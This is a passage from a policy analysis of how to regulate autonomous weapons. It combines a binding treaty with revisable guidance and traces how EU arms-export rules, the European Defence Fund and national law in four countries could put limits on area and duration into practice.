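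These examples suggest that limits on results can go into a treaty, even if they contain numbers, while methods for achieving those results belong in guidance. The usual division is between principles and technical detail. Numerical limits matter to engineers, who cannot design to a principle alone. If negotiators moved every number into soft law, the treaty would bind states only to phrases that each could interpret for itself.

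The third premise holds for the CCW. Its parties adopted the first rules on mines in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, which did not enter into force until the end of 1998 and bind only the states that accepted them. But some other treaties are much easier to update. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added a group of nerve agents to its lists less than two years after this was first proposed. The REAIM summits produce only voluntary texts, yet each new one has taken about a year and a half. Slow amendment is therefore as much a reason to write a better amendment procedure as to use soft law.

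On the fourth premise, GIGA argues that states face no enforceable consequences for breaking a voluntary commitment. Much the same is true of the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no court or permanent inspectorate. Soft law mainly lacks durability, as the suspension of the American declaration showed.

Even if the premises are broadly right, the conclusion also depends on the treaty and the guidance staying connected. An army could accept the treaty and ignore the guidance, or governments could write guidance that contradicts the treaty. International law offers three ways to connect them.

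### A treaty clause that requires guidance

The simplest way to link a treaty to soft law is to include an article that obliges the parties to produce guidance. The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention has one. The convention requires health warnings to cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet and says they should cover half or more. It also instructs the conference of the parties to propose guidelines for applying this and other articles. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines suggesting that governments consider plain packaging, which the convention does not mention. Australia made plain packaging compulsory in 2012. When other countries challenged the law at the World Trade Organization, the panel ruled for Australia and cited the guidelines.

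The tobacco convention requires health warnings to cover at least 30% of the packet, so guidelines can recommend larger warnings but cannot reduce them to 20%. A treaty on autonomous weapons could set a similar minimum, such as a ban on activating a weapon without a time limit.

The CCW already contains a small version of this design. Its 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war requires the parties to record their use of explosive munitions "as far as practicable", and to have regard to a voluntary annex of best practices on what to record. Nunn sees the protocol as a model for duties to log what an autonomous weapon did and to share the information after a conflict. The model is modest, because "as far as practicable" leaves armies a lot of discretion and nobody has updated the annex since 2003.

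### An annex that states can amend more easily

A treaty can also place technical detail in a binding annex with its own amendment procedure. The best-known example in arms control is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its central ban covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented. States must declare the chemicals on separate lists, called schedules, and let inspectors check them.

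In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent. The ban already covered Novichoks, but they were not on the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding some of them, and Russia made its own proposal. In November 2019 the conference of the parties adopted both by consensus, and the changes took effect in June 2020 without any parliament having to ratify them.

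A party sends its proposed change to the head of the organisation that administers the convention, who evaluates it. An executive council of 41 states then recommends whether to adopt it. If the council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change binds all parties after a further 180 days. If a party objects, the conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The procedure covers only administrative and technical changes, so parties cannot use it to rewrite the ban.

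States could copy this for autonomous weapons. An annex might list the data that a weapon has to record, or the types of weapon that need a human monitor in cities. But this would be harder than it was for chemical weapons. Chemists can define a nerve agent by its molecular structure, whereas engineers would argue about whether six drones that share data are a swarm. Governments also gave up little by listing the Novichoks, since no party claimed a right to use them. An annex that shortened the permitted flight time of a munition would deprive some army of a capability it had paid for. The governments that insist on consensus in Geneva are unlikely to accept a procedure that lets two-thirds of the parties impose such a loss on them.

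A weaker version lets a state opt out. Under the whaling convention of 1946, three-quarters of the members can change the binding schedule of catch limits, but a member that objects in time does not have to comply with the change. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. Opt-outs would make an annex on autonomous weapons easier to accept, but the states whose armies have the most advanced weapons would be the most likely to opt out.

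### Later agreement and practice

Non-binding guidance can also affect what a treaty means. Article 31(3) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret or apply the treaty, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. The United States has not joined the Vienna Convention, but international courts apply Article 31 as customary law.

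In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a later agreement between a treaty's parties on how to interpret it does not have to be binding. Suppose a treaty requires limits on how long an autonomous weapon can operate, and all its parties adopt non-binding guidance that commanders should justify each limit in writing. A court could then read the duty to set a limit as including a duty to have reasons for it.

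Later guidance counts as an agreement on what a treaty means only if all the treaty's parties accept it. When Australia sued Japan in 2010 over its whaling in the Antarctic, it relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. In its 2014 judgment, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions adopted by consensus or unanimously may help to interpret the whaling convention, but it refused to treat many of the resolutions as an agreement between the parties because Japan had not supported them. Australia won the case on other grounds. If sixty of eighty parties adopted guidance on autonomous weapons and the rest objected, the guidance would not count as such an agreement, though it could still influence armies and contracts.

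Practice can also loosen a rule. If several armies regularly released munitions for six hours and no other party protested, a government could claim that the parties had accepted six hours as a reasonable limit. States that want a strict reading would have to object each time, and they may be reluctant to criticize an ally at war.

### Which part should come first

In 2022 many campaigners wanted the treaty first. Human Rights Watch (2022) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called on states to stop waiting for the CCW and negotiate a binding instrument elsewhere as soon as possible. Stop Killer Robots' *Elements of a Treaty* (2020) had already proposed a general obligation that would state the central principle and guide the interpretation of everything else, with prohibitions and positive duties to put it into practice. All of this would be binding, so a government could not accept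 the principle and drop the rest. But the parties would have to amend the treaty whenever one of the detailed duties became outdated.

Others would start with soft law. In *Managing RAS*, a Dutch policy paper on robotic and autonomous systems, Klijn and Okano-Heijmans compare binding, soft and purely voluntary instruments. They acknowledge that binding law offers clarity and gives parliaments a say, but they favour agreeing on principles first and deriving rules later, because they consider binding agreement unrealistic in the current political climate. They also point out that binding law mostly governs a weapon's deployment, when it is too late to influence the companies that designed it. Soft instruments can include those companies from the start.

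Governments have tried the soft-first approach for several years. They adopted the guiding principles in 2019, and at least four more voluntary texts followed, but no treaty. The expert group never adopted the code of conduct that Vohs hoped for in 2022. According to Vohs, the American delegation said in 2021 that its own proposed code "could ultimately become a legally binding instrument", but five years later the United States helped to block negotiations on such an instrument. The voluntary texts gave negotiators material to work with, but they did not make the reluctant governments more willing to commit themselves.

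Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes the same disagreement among policymakers. Some fear that modest steps will use up the chance for meaningful regulation. Others regard even a political declaration as a foundation for later law. Blanchard thinks the "ban or bust" debate may hide both points on which states already agree and differences that would make a common way forward harder to find.

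The best reason for working on the treaty and the soft law at once is what Klijn and Okano-Heijmans call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time people do know, it is too entrenched to control. A detailed treaty written now would rest on too little knowledge, while one that waited for years of voluntary practice would come too late. Nunn illustrates the danger of waiting by comparing minefields, which deminers can map and clear, with targeting software, which spreads through armies and suppliers and can't be cleared in the same way. Under Treaty Plus, states would bind themselves to general limits early and add detail as they learned more.

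If states work on the treaty and the guidance together, a dispute over one paragraph of guidance could hold up the whole treaty. States can reduce this risk by letting the treaty enter into force without the guidance and setting a deadline, such as two years, for the first edition. Governments that already agree could draft that edition in the meantime without needing others' approval. The 45 states behind the latest REAIM text would be a natural group to start with.

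### One rule in several layers

The limits on area and duration show how the parts would fit together. In *Reinventing the wheel?* (2024), Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that earlier treaties often used restrictions to spell out what humanitarian law requires for a particular weapon. The 1996 protocol on mines, for instance, confines certain mines to clearly marked areas, and the protocol on blinding lasers names training as one of the precautions an army must take. Bruun suggests that states could do the same for autonomous weapons, and notes that the talks have already turned to limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

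The wording in this table is invented.

| Layer | What it contains | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A commander may use autonomous weapons only within limits on area and duration that make the effects of the use reasonably foreseeable | Binding |
| Guidance, first edition | For each munition, record the age of the intelligence, the expected number of civilian look-alikes and the error rate in similar terrain; tighten the limits until the chance of a false engagement is below a ceiling that the state has declared | Non-binding |
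| Review clause | The parties review the guidance every two years, or within six months if armies begin to use a new type of weapon | Binding |
| Guidance, second edition | Make the same calculation for all munitions released together; decide again before each further release | Non-binding, but relevant to interpretation if every party adopts it |

Suppose a state declares a ceiling of 2%. Its munition misidentifies 1% of the look-alikes it encounters, and there are two look-alikes per square kilometre. As in the earlier calculation about tractors, a munition confined to one square kilometre has about a 2% chance of a false engagement, so it meets the first edition's standard.

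The army then buys a swarm and releases twenty of these munitions, each over its own square kilometre. Each munition still meets the standard, but together they encounter forty look-alikes, and the chance that at least one attacks a tractor is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The first edition allows this because it was written with single munitions in mind. Under the second edition, the commander would have to count all twenty together. To get back to 2%, the army could reduce the search to one square kilometre in total, or the engineers could cut the error rate to about one in 2,000.

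The review can fix this only because the treaty limits the "use" of weapons. If it instead required "each weapon" to have a limited area, the army could reply that each one does, and that the new guidance adds a duty the treaty does not contain. The treaty's choice of noun therefore affects how far later experts can adapt the rule.

Someone also has to detect when armies begin to use swarms. Governments could report it but may prefer to keep new weapons secret. An ICRC (2018) blog post describes a hypothetical case in which hundreds of people film a swarm of small drones on their phones and analysts combine the footage. This might work over a city but probably not over a desert or the sea, so the treaty should let any party request a review on the basis of public evidence.

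The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution would still apply to each attack, so a declared ceiling would not permit killing civilians up to that rate. A 2% chance of hitting a school bus is much more serious than the same chance of hitting a tractor. Declaring the number would mainly make the commander's assumptions visible, so that a lawyer could challenge them.

The layered rule is also clearer about the earlier case of the swarm that searches a front-line district for six hours with no recall link. Under most official formulas, a government could defend the release by pointing to the timer. The layered rule would also require it to explain why intelligence gathered at launch would still be reliable in the sixth hour, in a populated area where the roads could fill at any time. It might succeed if the army had closed the district to traffic. Otherwise the commander would have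 to shorten the mission, shrink the area or use drones that somebody can recall.

### Guidance that weakens the treaty

Critics can object that flexible guidance will gradually weaken what the treaty requires. An army that finds a limit inconvenient could persuade the other parties to adopt an easier method of meeting it instead of breaking the treaty. For example, the next edition of the guidance might let commanders use error rates from the manufacturer's own test range. The treaty's text would stay the same, but the calculated chance of a false engagement would no longer reflect the conditions in which the weapon is used.

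The expert group's draft lost several strict provisions as governments revised it, so this fear is realistic. A treaty can limit the damage in two ways. It can set minimum standards that no guidance may lower, like the 30% rule for cigarette packets. It can also state that following the guidance does not prove compliance, so that a court or another party can still examine the attack itself. Governments could still write poor guidance under these safeguards, but they could not use it as a defence.

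Vohs raises the related problem that hard and soft law can work as "antagonists" when a non-binding text undermines a binding one. This is most likely if different governments write the two texts. A treaty drafted by Austria and Mexico and a code drafted by the United States would probably define control differently, and each side would cite its own text.

### Adopting only the soft part

A government that dislikes binding rules could endorse the guidance, decline the treaty and still describe itself as a responsible user of autonomous weapons. Nunn warns against letting negotiations drift into non-binding "best practices", because what happens on the battlefield would then set the default rules. Treaty Plus is most likely to fail in this way because the United States already prefers voluntary norms, and offering the two parts separately lets it accept the guidance without the treaty.

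One remedy is to let only parties to the treaty vote on new editions of the guidance. Other states could still follow the guidance and comment on drafts. This would give states whose armies will have to work with the guidance, for instance in coalitions, a reason to join the treaty. The incentive is probably weak for the United States, which writes its own rules and expects allies to adapt to them. Excluding American experts would also make the guidance worse, since few armies have more experience testing such weapons.

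Soft law without a treaty would be the present situation with better guidance, so it is not enough to defend Treaty Plus by saying, as Rubner would, that any agreement is better than none. That may be true, though, of a single army that improves its testing after endorsing the guidance.

### Too many instruments

Klijn and Okano-Heijmans list the growing number of agreements among the threats to purely voluntary instruments. An officer in a European army may already have to reconcile national doctrine, NATO's principles for AI, the REAIM texts and the eleven guiding principles. A treaty with its own guidance would add two more documents, and if the documents conflicted, a government could choose whichever was easiest to satisfy.

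Routine measures can solve most of this problem. The treaty can state that it prevails over any guidance, and the parties can maintain one numbered document instead of issuing a new text at each meeting. They can also publish a comparison that shows which REAIM recommendation or NATO principle corresponds to which paragraph. This would show readers whether two texts differ in substance or only in wording, though it would not remove real disagreements, such as the one over whether control beforehand is enough.

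A treaty without guidance might be no simpler for soldiers, because each army would write its own instructions for applying it and coalition partners would have to reconcile them.

### Whether the November 2026 mandate leaves room

The CCW parties have asked the expert group to draft one instrument by 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. On a strict reading, this is the choice between two forms that Vohs criticised in 2022. But the protocol on explosive remnants of war is a single instrument with a binding body and a voluntary annex. The group could propose the same structure under its current mandate and include clauses that require guidance and regular reviews.

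A protocol would also change who holds the veto. Any CCW party can block the protocol's adoption, but once adopted it binds only the states that consent to it, and it enters into force once twenty have done so. If the protocol set up its own conference, as earlier ones have, only its members would take part in decisions on the guidance. A military power that allowed the protocol's adoption but did not join could not block the second edition of the guidance, though it might foresee this and block the protocol instead.

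A greater difficulty is that the group has to write the text before anyone knows whether it will be binding, while Treaty Plus requires drafters to decide, sentence by sentence, what should bind states and what should only advise them. Drafters working on a single text of unknown force will repeatedly face the choice between "shall" and "should" over which the September text lost a paragraph, and the easiest solution each time is vaguer wording.

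They could avoid this by writing two parts from the first session in 2027. A short part would contain duties in treaty language, including the limits on area and duration, and a longer one would contain methods and examples. Governments that oppose a treaty could still work on both, since neither would bind them before a further decision. The short part would probably be harder to agree on, but everyone would know which sentences were in dispute.

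According to Article 36, France, Germany and twelve other NATO states joined a group led by Brazil in declaring the draft elements ready for negotiation, but Britain did not. Several of the states that joined build advanced weapons and would have to apply any rules they wrote.

The mandate therefore allows Treaty Plus but does not favour it. If the group produces two parts and states fail to reach consensus on a protocol in 2028, the United States and Russia could offer to adopt only the longer, voluntary part. Before accepting, supporters of Treaty Plus would need another forum for the short, binding part, such as the General Assembly.

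## From a common position to national law

States will apply any agreement reached in Geneva to their commanders through national laws, contracts and orders. Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons can start work on these before 2028 by adopting a common position among themselves. The European Union adopted one for arms exports, and in 2018 its parliament called for one on autonomous weapons.

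### Statements, political positions and binding decisions

Diplomats use the term "common position" for commitments of very different strength. The weakest is a joint statement, in which several governments tell a meeting their current view but remain free to change it by the next session. In September 2025, for example, France, Germany and 37 other CCW parties declared the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to the Lieber Institute.

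A political common position is a stance that all the members of an organisation have agreed to take, so one diplomat can speak for all of them. A government that departs from it does not break any law, though it does annoy its partners.

Every EU member state must align its national policy with binding EU foreign-policy decisions. Until December 2009 the EU called such a decision a "common position", which is why people still mistake it for a statement of political position. On military subjects, the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, can adopt one only if no government objects. Enforcement is weak because the EU treaties largely exclude foreign policy from review by the EU's Court of Justice, as Vroege explains in *A constitutional perspective on EU arms controls* (2024).

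The Council of the EU used both a binding decision and political conclusions when it revised its arms-export rules in 2025. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) changed the criteria that governments must apply, while *Council conclusions on arms export control* (2025) only renewed a commitment to promote cooperation and convergence.

*Mapping the debate on LAWS at the CCW* (Boulanin, 2016) found that the EU could not take a clear stance on autonomous weapons because its members lacked a common perspective. Two years later, the European Parliament passed its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The resolution called for a common position before the CCW parties met that November. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) reports that this position was to ensure meaningful human control over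 a weapon's critical functions, "including during deployment".

The Parliament cannot make foreign policy, so its resolution was not binding. Its members also wanted different things. A separate text, the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution* (2018), also asked for a common position with provisions on meaningful human control, but warned against "too many self-imposed restrictions".

Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign-policy chief, set out the EU's position to the European Parliament that September. According to *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), international law applies to all weapon systems, and humans must decide on the use of lethal force, control the weapons and remain accountable. The EU has since endorsed the two-tier approach too, but all this is still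 a political position. The EU has no binding decision on how much human control its members' armies must keep, so a member state that fielded the swarm with no recall link would contradict the EU's statements without breaking any EU foreign-policy act.

### The arms-export precedent

The EU's rules on arms exports went through all these stages. EU leaders agreed on common criteria at summits in 1991 and 1992, and the Council turned them into a non-binding code of conduct in 1998. *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* made them binding in 2008. Nonproliferation E-Learning's *The development of arms and dual-use export control instruments* attributes the early agreement to mergers in the arms industry, growing concern for human rights, and scandals over illegal or irresponsible sales by European companies. Europe has so far had no comparable scandal over autonomous weapons.

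The Common Position requires each government to assess every application for an export licence against eight criteria. For instance, it must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment for serious violations of humanitarian law. A government may be stricter but not more lenient, and its legislation must enable it to control the listed equipment. The Council of the EU (2025) advises on interpreting the criteria in a User's Guide, which can be revised and "does not replace the Common Position in any way". The structure is therefore close to Treaty Plus.

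The Common Position also discourages governments from undercutting one another. If one state refuses a licence, it tells the others why in a confidential notice. For the next three years, any state that wants to approve an essentially identical sale must first consult the state that refused, and explain its reasons if it goes ahead.

A Dutch case shows how these criteria can become binding in a national court. According to Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025), Dutch export rules bar a licence where international obligations, including the Common Position, require a refusal. In 2016 the government issued a general licence for parts of the F-35 fighter. Campaigners later went to court to stop deliveries to Israel.

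In October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence under the "clear risk" test. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2025) explains, however, that the court found no duty to reassess a licence when new information appears, only that a government which chooses to reassess must use the agreed criteria. PAX, a campaign group involved in the case, reports in *Crucial victory* that the exports remain prohibited.

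Dutch judges could apply an EU act over which the EU's own court has almost no jurisdiction, because a clause in Dutch law allowed it. A binding EU decision on autonomous weapons would need a similar clause in national law. That clause would be harder to use, because an export licence is a formal decision that somebody can challenge, while an officer's choice of a search area is usually secret and the people it affects live in another country.

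Elsewhere states apply the same eight criteria very differently. Maletta (2025), in *ReArm Europe*, a study of EU arms export controls, describes how some members restricted sales to Saudi Arabia over its conduct in Yemen while others continued to sell. The same happened with Israel after October 2023. Germany's 2018 suspension of sales to Saudi Arabia also affected French weapons containing German parts. Vroege blames these differences on the open wording of the criteria and the lack of central review. Euronews' *How Europe's defence push is testing existing arms export rules* (2026) notes that the member states' working group shares information but cannot overrule a national decision. The EU also cannot penalise a government that misapplies the criteria, according to the Centre for European Reform's *The EU needs an effective common arms export policy*.

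The volume of decisions makes uneven results likely. Member states issued more than 31,000 licences in 2024, worth nearly €316 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). Maletta still sees some convergence over the years, and notes that national control has let the stricter governments act on their concerns. The precedent suggests that a common position can standardise the criteria governments apply but not the decisions they reach. "Sufficient human control" would be at least as open to interpretation as "clear risk", while a maximum duration in minutes would be less so.

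The 2025 revision also linked export licensing directly to the talks in Geneva. Governments must now refuse exports that would be inconsistent with their obligations under the CCW "and the relevant Protocols". If the CCW's member states adopted a protocol restricting transfers of autonomous weapons, every EU state that joined the protocol would have to apply the restriction to export licences without any further EU decision. A protocol covering only use would have much less effect on exports.

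Through this link, a weaker common position can also weaken national law. The 2008 text mentioned the members' commitment not to export any anti-personnel mines. The 2025 text refers instead to their obligations under the Mine Ban Convention, which five EU members have since left.

### The European Defence Fund and the AI Act

The EU's one binding rule on autonomous weapons governs funding. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) established the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development by companies from several countries and has a budget of about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls this regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

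As the regulation stood in December 2025, Article 10(6) excluded from funding any product that international law prohibits. It also excluded the development of lethal autonomous weapons that, in "strikes against humans", leave no "possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets to choose and whether to attack them. The fund could still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

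Several of these words leave a company room to argue:

- "Possibility" does not mean that anyone has to exercise control. A munition with one mode in which an operator approves each target and another in which software does would arguably qualify, even if the army always used the second.
- "Strikes against humans" clearly covers a drone that searches for soldiers. It is less clear whether it covers a munition that searches for tanks with soldiers inside.
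- The regulation does not define "meaningful human control", so the people who assess proposals have to decide what it means.

The exception for countermeasures probably matters little for a gun that shoots down missiles, since such a gun doesn't strike humans anyway. It could matter more if a company described an offensive system as a countermeasure.

The companies first submit an ethics self-assessment with their proposal. The European Commission screens it with the help of independent experts and must reject proposals that are not ethically acceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups opposed to the arms trade, describes the self-assessments as "basically a box-ticking exercise". The network is not neutral, but it has identified a weakness, because a written proposal cannot show how much control an operator will have over a weapon that nobody has built yet. The Commission can write conditions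 into the funding agreement, so it could require a demonstration later.

The rule does not ban anything, so a member state can still pay for a project from its own budget if the Commission rejects it. The regulation also expressly leaves export policy to the member states. The fund averages about €1.35 billion a year, or 0.4% of the roughly €340 billion that EU members spent on defence in 2024. It ends in 2027, and the exclusion will lapse with it unless the next fund has the same rule.

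The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has no such condition because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires human oversight of software that screens job applicants but not of software that selects targets. The exclusion had a legal reason, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but it also let governments avoid a difficult argument. A company that sells the same image-recognition model to a car maker and an army has to follow the Act only for the civilian product.

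The two laws differ because the EU can more easily attach conditions to its own funding than regulate how armies use their weapons.

### One limit in a national system

Suppose a state has accepted the rule that commanders may use autonomous weapons only within limits on area and duration that make the effects reasonably foreseeable. For a munition that searches for armoured vehicles, its experts set the limits at one square kilometre and thirty minutes. The table shows how these limits might pass through the national system. The details are invented, and countries divide the work differently.

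| Step | Who decides | What the limit becomes | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | A duty to limit area and duration | The published act and regulations |
| Weapons review | The defence ministry's lawyers, advised by engineers | Approval only for use within the limits | A signed review that lists the conditions |
| Procurement specification | The ministry's purchasing agency | A boundary and a timer that the crew cannot override | The contract and design documents |
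| Testing | A test centre independent of the manufacturer | Trials with jamming, wind and outdated maps | Complete flight data, including failures |
| Rules of engagement | The government and senior commanders | A list of who may approve which area and time | The written order for each mission |
| Training | The training command | Exercises in which crews must reject unsafe settings | Individual results, with an expiry date |
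| Records | The unit, checked by an outside inspector | An automatic log of settings, times and software version | Logs that match the orders |
| Criminal and disciplinary law | Military prosecutors and courts | Penalties for exceeding the limits | Investigation files and judgments |
| Export licence | The licensing ministry | Sale only with the boundary and timer locked | The buyer's certificate and later inspections |

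In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, Cottier (2023) assigns the state that uses a weapon a particular responsibility to test it in advance and to verify the settings in which its use can be lawful. Most of the work listed in the table therefore comes before anyone launches the munition.

Britain has turned weapons treaties into criminal law before. Its Landmines Act of 1998 and a 2010 act on cluster munitions set maximum sentences of fourteen years in prison. Those acts prohibit objects, which are easier to describe than a manner of use. For autonomous weapons, a parliament could put the general duty in the statute and leave the figures to regulations that a minister can update and parliament can reject.

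Lawyers need to see the munition's specification before anyone signs the contract. If they first see the munition after the ministry has bought it, they can write rules restricting its use but cannot easily have a timer added.

Testers must then check whether the munition stays inside the approved area under jamming. Suppose the area is a square with sides of one kilometre, and that without satellite navigation the munition may misjudge its position by 100 metres. The software must turn it back 100 metres inside each edge, which leaves a square with sides of 800 metres, or 64% of the approved area. If the munition never leaves the approved area in 300 flights with jamming, the testers can be 95% confident that it would leave in fewer than about 1% of flights under the same conditions.

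In combat, someone will want to exceed the thirty-minute limit. The rules of engagement could let a battalion commander approve the standard limits and require a higher headquarters to approve larger ones. If the weapons review does not allow the larger limits, the headquarters would have to ask for a new review. Every army also has procedures for urgent wartime purchases, which could bypass the review and the tests. The statute should therefore state who may waive each step and for how long.

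A munition destroys its own computer when it explodes, so the launcher should keep a copy of the settings. Even for a weapon without a radio link, that copy would show the boundary, the time limit, the software version and who approved the mission, though not what the munition's sensors detected.

Disciplinary law could also fill part of the accountability gap that Crootof describes. It is much easier to prove that an officer set the timer to six hours when the order allowed thirty minutes than to prove an intention to kill civilians. American military law, for example, punishes both disobeying a regulation and neglecting a duty. But the penalty would be far lighter than for a war crime, and an officer who kept to the limits would have committed no offence even if the munition killed civilians.

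An exporting government has least control over the munition after delivery. It can demand a locked timer, but the buyer's engineers may unlock it. Since 2025 the Common Position has expressly allowed governments to require buyers to accept verification. An exporter could therefore ask to inspect the launch records and withhold spare parts or software updates if the buyer refuses.

### Law and policy in four countries

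Germany, France, Britain and the United States all have binding laws on war crimes and arms exports, but none appears to have a statute that specifies how much human control an autonomous weapon requires. They regulate that mainly through policy, which a minister can change without a vote in parliament.

| State | Binding national law | Status of the weapons review | Policy that the government can change |
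|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Permits for making, moving and selling weapons of war; code of international crimes | Additional Protocol I has the rank of a federal statute | Armed forces' guidelines against fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| France | Defence code, which requires permission for arms exports; war crimes in the penal code | The protocol ranks above ordinary statutes | 2019 strategy on defence AI; rejection of "fully autonomous" lethal weapons |
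| Britain | Export Control Act 2002; Armed Forces Act 2006; war crimes legislation | A duty under international law that no act of Parliament repeats | Promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons; criteria for arms exports |
| United States | Arms Export Control Act; military justice code; War Crimes Act | Required only by Pentagon policy | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |

Germany's policy looks the strictest of the four. According to the Lieber Institute, the country's military guidelines explicitly reject fully autonomous lethal systems without meaningful human oversight, and the government regards such control as required by humanitarian law. Yet Germany's national security strategy does not mention military AI. A future minister could rewrite the guidelines but not humanitarian law, so how much protection Germany's position offers depends on whether its courts would agree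 that the law requires human control.

France was the first EU member to publish a strategy on defence AI. The Lieber Institute finds that the document focuses more on acquiring AI quickly than on governing it. France has also built dedicated institutions for military AI, which could eventually check compliance if the government gave them that job.

Britain could loosen its policy without rewording its promise, since the government judges what suits the context. British courts do not normally enforce a treaty that Parliament has not written into domestic law, so someone who suspected the ministry had skipped a weapons review would have little chance of forcing it to do one.

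In the United States, the secretary of defense can revise or revoke Directive 3000.09, but a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify Congress of changes within thirty days. A 2024 law requires regular reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws leave the level of human judgement to the Pentagon. The reports could still matter, because members of Congress control the budget and can question officials about a weapon they dislike.

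In Germany and France, a future protocol would become part of national law on ratification, although judges might find a general duty of human control too vague to apply without more detailed legislation. Britain would probably pass a new act, as it did for landmines. An American president could adopt the same limits by directive in a day, but ratifying the protocol would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

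### Whether common positions spread

Supporters of a European common position hope other countries would copy it, and the spread of the EU's arms-export criteria gives some reason for that hope. Member states must use their "best endeavours" to persuade other exporters to apply the criteria, and a report by the Council of the EU (2026) describes their work with selected countries. Several states outside the EU have aligned with the criteria, and Britain kept a similar list of eight as national policy after leaving the EU. But the United States, Russia and China follow their own export rules, so the criteria have spread mostly among governments that already had close ties with the EU.

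The market could spread a standard further. Most projects under the European Defence Fund need companies from at least three countries, and at least two governments must be interested in buying a prototype. Designing one weapon that meets the fund's condition on human control is cheaper than designing a different version for each country. Ukraine joined the fund in December 2025, so the condition now applies to Ukrainian companies that want its money, but they can still develop weapons that don't meet it if the Ukrainian army pays for them.

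Armies that fight together also have a practical reason to agree on limits. If a German unit may use a munition for thirty minutes and an ally may use it for six hours, a joint headquarters has to plan separate missions or apply the shorter limit to both. But the need for compatibility favours the largest partner's rules, strict or not. The Lieber Institute connects Britain's preference for flexible wording with its close military cooperation with the United States. A small European army that works mostly with American forces might adopt the American standard for the same reason.

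The need for secrecy is a legitimate obstacle. If a government announced a thirty-minute limit, enemy crews would know how long to hide. It could publish the requirement to set a limit and keep the figure secret, much as it reports the value of its arms exports without revealing how the weapons work. States could also adapt the confidential notices they use for refused export licences. A state whose lawyers had rejected a munition could warn its partners, and a partner that wanted an almost identical one would have to consult it first. Weapons reviews reveal more than export refusals do, including a sensor's weaknesses, so governments would probably share them only with close allies.

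Governments also guard their control over defence. In their 2025 review of the export rules, they discussed how to decide on exports of jointly produced weapons but agreed only on a non-binding list of options. Maletta takes this as a sign of how hard it will be to agree on more. They would presumably be even more reluctant to accept common rules on weapons for their own armies.

Joint production could meanwhile weaken the stricter states' control over exports. Under one option, the country that assembles a weapon decides on its export, and countries that supply only parts give up most of their influence over that decision. For example, a Dutch company might write the software that recognises targets, while another government decided who could buy the munition. The EU is also making it easier to move military goods between its members. Großwald's *European Parliament Adopts the Defence Readiness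 Omnibus* (2026) reports that a package of laws adopted in September includes two new transfer licences. EUbusiness' *Final green light to laws boosting EU defence industry* (2026) reports that the package received final approval in October. Faster transfers help countries rearm, but they also give suppliers fewer chances to object.

European governments do not fully control the technology either. According to the Lieber Institute, even their flagship programmes rely heavily on American cloud services, high-end components and algorithms that combine sensor data. A ministry that buys closed software may be unable to check how a timer works or to read the logs. It can demand access in the contract, but it has little bargaining power if no European company sells an alternative. Britain, Italy and Japan are also jointly developing one of Europe's two big fighter projects, and a binding EU decision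 would cover only Italy.

The greatest obstacle to such a decision is disagreement inside the EU. The Lieber Institute counts the Netherlands and various Nordic, Baltic and central and eastern European states, along with Britain, among those that prefer flexible wording. Any of the five members that left the Mine Ban Convention could veto a binding decision on autonomous weapons. A text that Estonia, Poland, Ireland and Austria could all accept today would probably resemble the expert group's, with a general duty of control and few firm limits. It would still have some value, because national courts could cite it and governments could tighten it later, as they did with the export criteria.

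The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, is a wider forum that includes Britain, Türkiye and Ukraine. Cottier's report suggested starting work there if the Geneva talks produced nothing within a reasonable time. No single state can veto most of the Council's decisions, but its founding statute excludes national defence. A convention on police use of autonomous weapons would therefore fit its mandate better than one on military use.

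A small group of willing governments could move faster than either organisation. In 2019 France and Germany made their own agreement on exporting jointly produced weapons, which Spain joined in 2021. The UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025) sets out a similar arrangement that refers to the EU criteria but also accommodates states outside the EU. These agreements offer a model, but governments that cooperate closely can agree to be more lenient as easily as to be stricter. The Franco-German agreement, for example, commits its parties not to oppose each other's exports except on grounds of national security.

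For autonomous weapons, such a group could begin with a munition its members intend to buy together. They could write the boundary, the timer and the launch record into the joint specification and agree on who may waive them. A country that joined the purchase later would receive a weapon with those limits built in, regardless of the position it had taken in Geneva.
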